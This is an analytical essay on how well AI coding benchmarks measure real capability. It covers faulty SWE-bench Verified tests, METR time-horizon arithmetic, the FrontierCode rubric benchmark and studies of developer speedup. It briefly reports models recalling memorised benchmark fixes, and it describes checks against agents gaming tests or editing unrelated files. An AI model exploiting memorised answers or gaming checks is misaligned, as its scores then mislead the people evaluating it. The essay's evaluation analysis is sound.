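OpenAI found a larger share of faulty tasks than Brand and Denain had in 2025, when they estimated it at 5% to 10%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82, which is 16% of the whole benchmark.

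In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that the issue never mentioned. One issue was a request for the Python tool pylint to read type hints, which are notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The hidden tests import a function named get_annotation, so if a correct solution gives its function any other name, the import fails before the tests can run. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work beyond what the issue described. One sympy task describes a single bug in a function, but its tests come from a PR that fixed three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and failed on the other two.

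The 59.4% and METR's 3.7% measure different things. OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, where faulty tests are most likely, and counted the flawed ones. METR counted issues where the tests rejected a good patch. A flawed task doesn't always lead to such a rejection, because an agent that fails an unfair test may also have written bad code.

OpenAI also found that models had memorized parts of the benchmark. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce some of the human fixes or the exact wording of issues. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case by recalling a later version's release notes. Memorization raises test scores, but probably also raises merge rates, since a remembered human fix should look good to a maintainer.

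OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks also graded by automated tests. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken.

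This second audit found that many tests were too strict, as before, but that others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents did so in 4.1%. According to OpenAI, part of the trouble is that developers write the tests in a PR to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and not to judge every other possible solution.

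Better tests could catch more of the functional errors behind the maintainers' rejections, but code that works and ignores a project's conventions would still pass. It is hard to say how much they would narrow the gap METR measured. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its audit findings without a label for each task, so finding out how many of METR's 95 issues had faulty tests would require auditing them again.

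## Late 2026: what the gap means for time-horizon trends

In METR's March study, the newest model's time horizon was six or seven times as long under tests as under maintainer review. The study could not show whether that ratio was growing. This matters for forecasts because a constant ratio delays each milestone by a fixed amount, while a growing ratio makes test scores less reliable every year.

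### The arithmetic of level and slope

If the test-scored horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, then after *t* months it is

$$h_{\text{tests}}(t) = h_0 \cdot 2^{t/D}$$

Suppose human review divides every horizon by the same number *k*. The human-scored horizon is then

$$h_{\text{review}}(t) = \frac{h_0}{k} \cdot 2^{t/D} = h_0 \cdot 2^{(t - D\log_2 k)/D}$$

The review-scored horizon is shorter but also doubles every *D* months. It therefore reaches any given length *D* log₂ *k* months after the test-scored horizon does, where *k* is the ratio of the test-scored horizon to the review-scored one. The table gives this delay for the smallest and largest ratios in the March study and for a ratio of 7. The doubling times are the seven months METR first reported and the 3.6 months in press reports of its November 2026 update.

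| Ratio *k* | Doublings of delay | Delay at 7 months per doubling | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 7 months | 4 months |
| 7 | 2.8 | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20 | 4.3 | 30 months | 16 months |

The gap changes over time if the two trends have different slopes. Suppose test-scored horizons double every four months and human-scored ones every six. In two years, the first would grow 64-fold and the second 16-fold, so a ratio of 7 between them would become 28. Human-scored horizons would initially need 17 months to reach the current level of test-scored ones, and two years later they would need 29 months to close the gap to the test-scored level at that time.

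The March ratio may not apply to METR's own tasks. It comes from SWE-bench Verified, where most issues take less than an hour, and horizons differ between the two sets of tasks even when a program scores both. GPT-5's horizon was 39 minutes on SWE-bench Verified and about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's tasks, according to METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

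There is also a statistical reason to expect a smaller ratio on longer tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data from 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

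Most of the gap between the March study's test-based and maintainer-based horizons lies in that 2-to-30-minute range, where a modest drop in the success rate shortens the horizon by a large factor. The same drop would shorten a horizon of several hours by a smaller factor. Fithian studied METR's tasks, not SWE-bench, so this evidence is only suggestive, but it's a good reason not to divide today's horizons by seven.

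### How well the growth rate holds up

The time-horizon paper, now titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), has the earliest evidence on slope. In its messiness analysis, models improved at a similar pace on messier and cleaner tasks, so messiness acted much like a constant *k*. At a loss of about 8 percentage points per messy feature, four extra features would lower a model's success rate from 50% to 18%. On the paper's success curve with *b* = 1, that is equivalent to dividing the horizon by 4.6.

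This is reassuring about messy work but less so about human review, because a program scored the messier tasks too. The comparison therefore could not reveal a problem that only a human reviewer would notice.

Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote a note on its limitations for METR in January 2026. He still trusted the long-run trend of time horizons doubling every six to seven months, but cared much less about any one model's exact horizon. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Kwa said he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

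He also pointed out that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, partly because models perceive screens poorly. METR found similar exponential trends across domains despite these gaps. If horizons double every seven months, a gap of 40 to 100 times amounts to a delay of roughly three to four years.

But Kwa's note also strengthens the best reason to expect *k* to grow, which is METR's 2025 hypothesis that reinforcement learning favors work a program can check. To make an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate real-world performance, METR would have to build more realistic training exercises than the AI companies do, which is hard.

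Errors in the human completion times seem to be a smaller worry. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no successful ones. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting failed attempts lengthened them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong as well, but this has not been tested.

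The choice of tasks affects the slope more. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged suite, Time Horizon 1.1, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, just inside the earlier confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. If adding similar tasks can shorten the estimated doubling time by a fifth, switching to human grading could plausibly change it by as much.

### METR's November 2026 update

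By early 2026, the task suite was nearly too easy to measure the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the number literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the completion times for many of those were guesses. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

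On November 20, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The updated suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Dividing a 40-hour week by the March ratios of 2 to 20 gives 2 to 20 hours, so those ratios are of very little use for estimating how much mergeable work today's models can do.

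The update also covers tasks where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

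Yet models have improved at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal reports that no model clears the bar on judgment-heavy work. A borderline design might well be competent by general standards but not one METR would want to run, which would mostly reconcile the two accounts.

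Either way, these ratings are evidence of progress but not of how fast it is happening. Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades, because the difference between them might be one doubling of the time horizon or five. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

### FrontierCode: maintainers' standards in an automated benchmark

Human review is slow and expensive, so one way to measure a trend is to write down the reviewers' standards and have a program apply them. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tried this with a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each, and decided what counted as mergeable in their own projects.

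Each task has a rubric made up of blockers, which the code must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and non-blockers, such as readability. A submission that misses any blocker scores zero. Any other submission passes, and its score is the weighted share of rubric items it satisfies.

Several checks address faults found in METR's two studies. One runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where good tests should fail. Another looks for changes to files the agent had no reason to touch. To assess code quality, a language model compares the changes with a written description of what the maintainer wants. A model can also adapt the reference tests when a correct solution fails only because it uses a different function name, a common cause of unfair failures in SWE-bench Verified.

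One task is to create a function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used it for the first line of a long warning and sent the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its messages, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the submission fails.

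In the June 2026 results, Opus 4.8 led on all three of the benchmark's overlapping subsets. On Diamond, the hardest subset, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.7%. The table compares Opus 4.8 with Kimi K2.6, the best open-source model. The last two rows are derived from the first three and are approximate, because Cognition reports each model at its best reasoning setting, which may differ between subsets.

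| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond (hardest 50) | 13.4% | 3.8% |
| Main (hardest 100, including Diamond) | 34.3% | 16% |
| Extended (all 150) | 51.8% | 37% |
| Middle 50 only | about 55% | about 28% |
| Easiest 50 only | about 87% | about 79% |

Opus 4.8 came close to the maintainers' standard on one third of the tasks and fell far short of it on another. Comparing scores across subsets can reverse a ranking. Kimi's 37% on Extended is higher than Opus's 34.3% on Main, although Opus beats Kimi on both subsets. A chart that joined a Diamond score from one month to a Main score from another would show a false jump. Scores from different versions of the benchmark would have the same problem if Cognition had changed the tasks, the weights or the list of blockers between versions.

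The June scores also predate Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they cannot give a time horizon without human completion times for the tasks. But scores like these could eventually measure the gap directly, because the rubric separates correct behavior from the other requirements. Cognition could publish two pass rates for each new model on the same 150 tasks, one for behavior alone and one for all blockers. If the first kept rising faster than the second, that would be much better evidence of a widening gap than METR's five models could provide.

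The claim that FrontierCode wrongly accepts 81% fewer solutions than SWE-Bench Pro comes from Cognition, which has a commercial interest in how people judge coding tools. Kwa's point about training also applies to rubrics. FrontierCode's tasks are private, which limits memorization, but AI companies can write similar rubrics and train models on them. Scores could then rise faster than maintainers' opinion of the code.

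### OpenAI's own tasks and Naam's critique

Evidence also comes from the work that employees of AI companies actually give to AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

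If the typical task length is 2.8 hours and METR's curve has *b* = 1, these figures give a rough 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2.4 hours in October. That is a doubling every 4.6 months, a little slower than METR's 3.6. The doubling time depends heavily on *b*, which two success rates cannot determine. It would be 2.3 months with *b* = 0.5 and 9.3 months with *b* = 2. The October horizon depends less on *b* because the success rate that month, 46%, is close to 50%. It is 2 to 2.6 hours in all three cases, far below a work week.

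The writer Ramez Naam thinks the gap is large and widening. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with horizons inferred from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons for the models in use are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Using his estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model as of September 1, the ratios are 133 and 177, which implies internal horizons of 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

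Naam responds to three objections: that ECI may be the wrong measure, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The objection about Anthropic does little to weaken the ratio of 33, because the figures behind that ratio are comparable. The ECI objection is more serious, because Naam compares the internal data with a conversion from other benchmarks, not with horizons METR measured.

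Impossible tasks could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With *b* = 1, that would make its 80% horizon look four times shorter, while its 50% horizon would shrink by only 30%. The 80% horizon is therefore a poor test of whether benchmarks overstate what models can do.

The comparison also depends on whose working time is used. METR times people who are new to a project and compares them to new hires or freelancers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know their own code, the 5- to 18-fold difference that METR once found between outsiders and maintainers would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between 2 and 7. That range is similar to the ratios from the March study, though the adjustment is based on five issues.

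Even so, Naam is right to reject the claim that an AI with a week-long horizon can take over a week of an experienced researcher's work. It is harder to establish that the gap is widening, because the internal tasks are not a fixed set. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, reported that agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers hand over harder work as they come to trust the agents, success rates will rise more slowly than ability does. A shift toward easy jobs, such as checking on training runs, would make success rates rise faster than ability.

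### Whether developers now work faster

A longer horizon is by itself weak evidence of how much time AI saves. Kwa wrote that converting horizons into time savings would require data on how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves. He also warned that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because a more capable model's failures may be more complicated and take longer to fix.

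METR tried to measure the savings directly by repeating its trial of experienced developers. In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models speed developers up materially, whereas early-2025 models had slowed them down, but that the method no longer gave reliable estimates. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 50% on the other half. If the developer withholds the second half, the trial measures a saving of 10% when the true average is 30%. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than the one in its raw data.

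Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. If someone finishes three tasks in the same hour and divides their attention equally, each task takes an hour by the clock but only 20 minutes of their attention. Timing each task separately therefore misses most of the benefit.

A pilot study from November avoids both problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. This compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be considerably larger. But a program can measure running time exactly, which makes this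 the kind of task where AI should do best.

Estimates of time saved can also be too high if they leave out work done after the code is merged. A September 2026 study found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for merged PRs from agents as for those from humans. At that ratio, if 20% of human PRs needed a fix, about 29% of agent PRs would.
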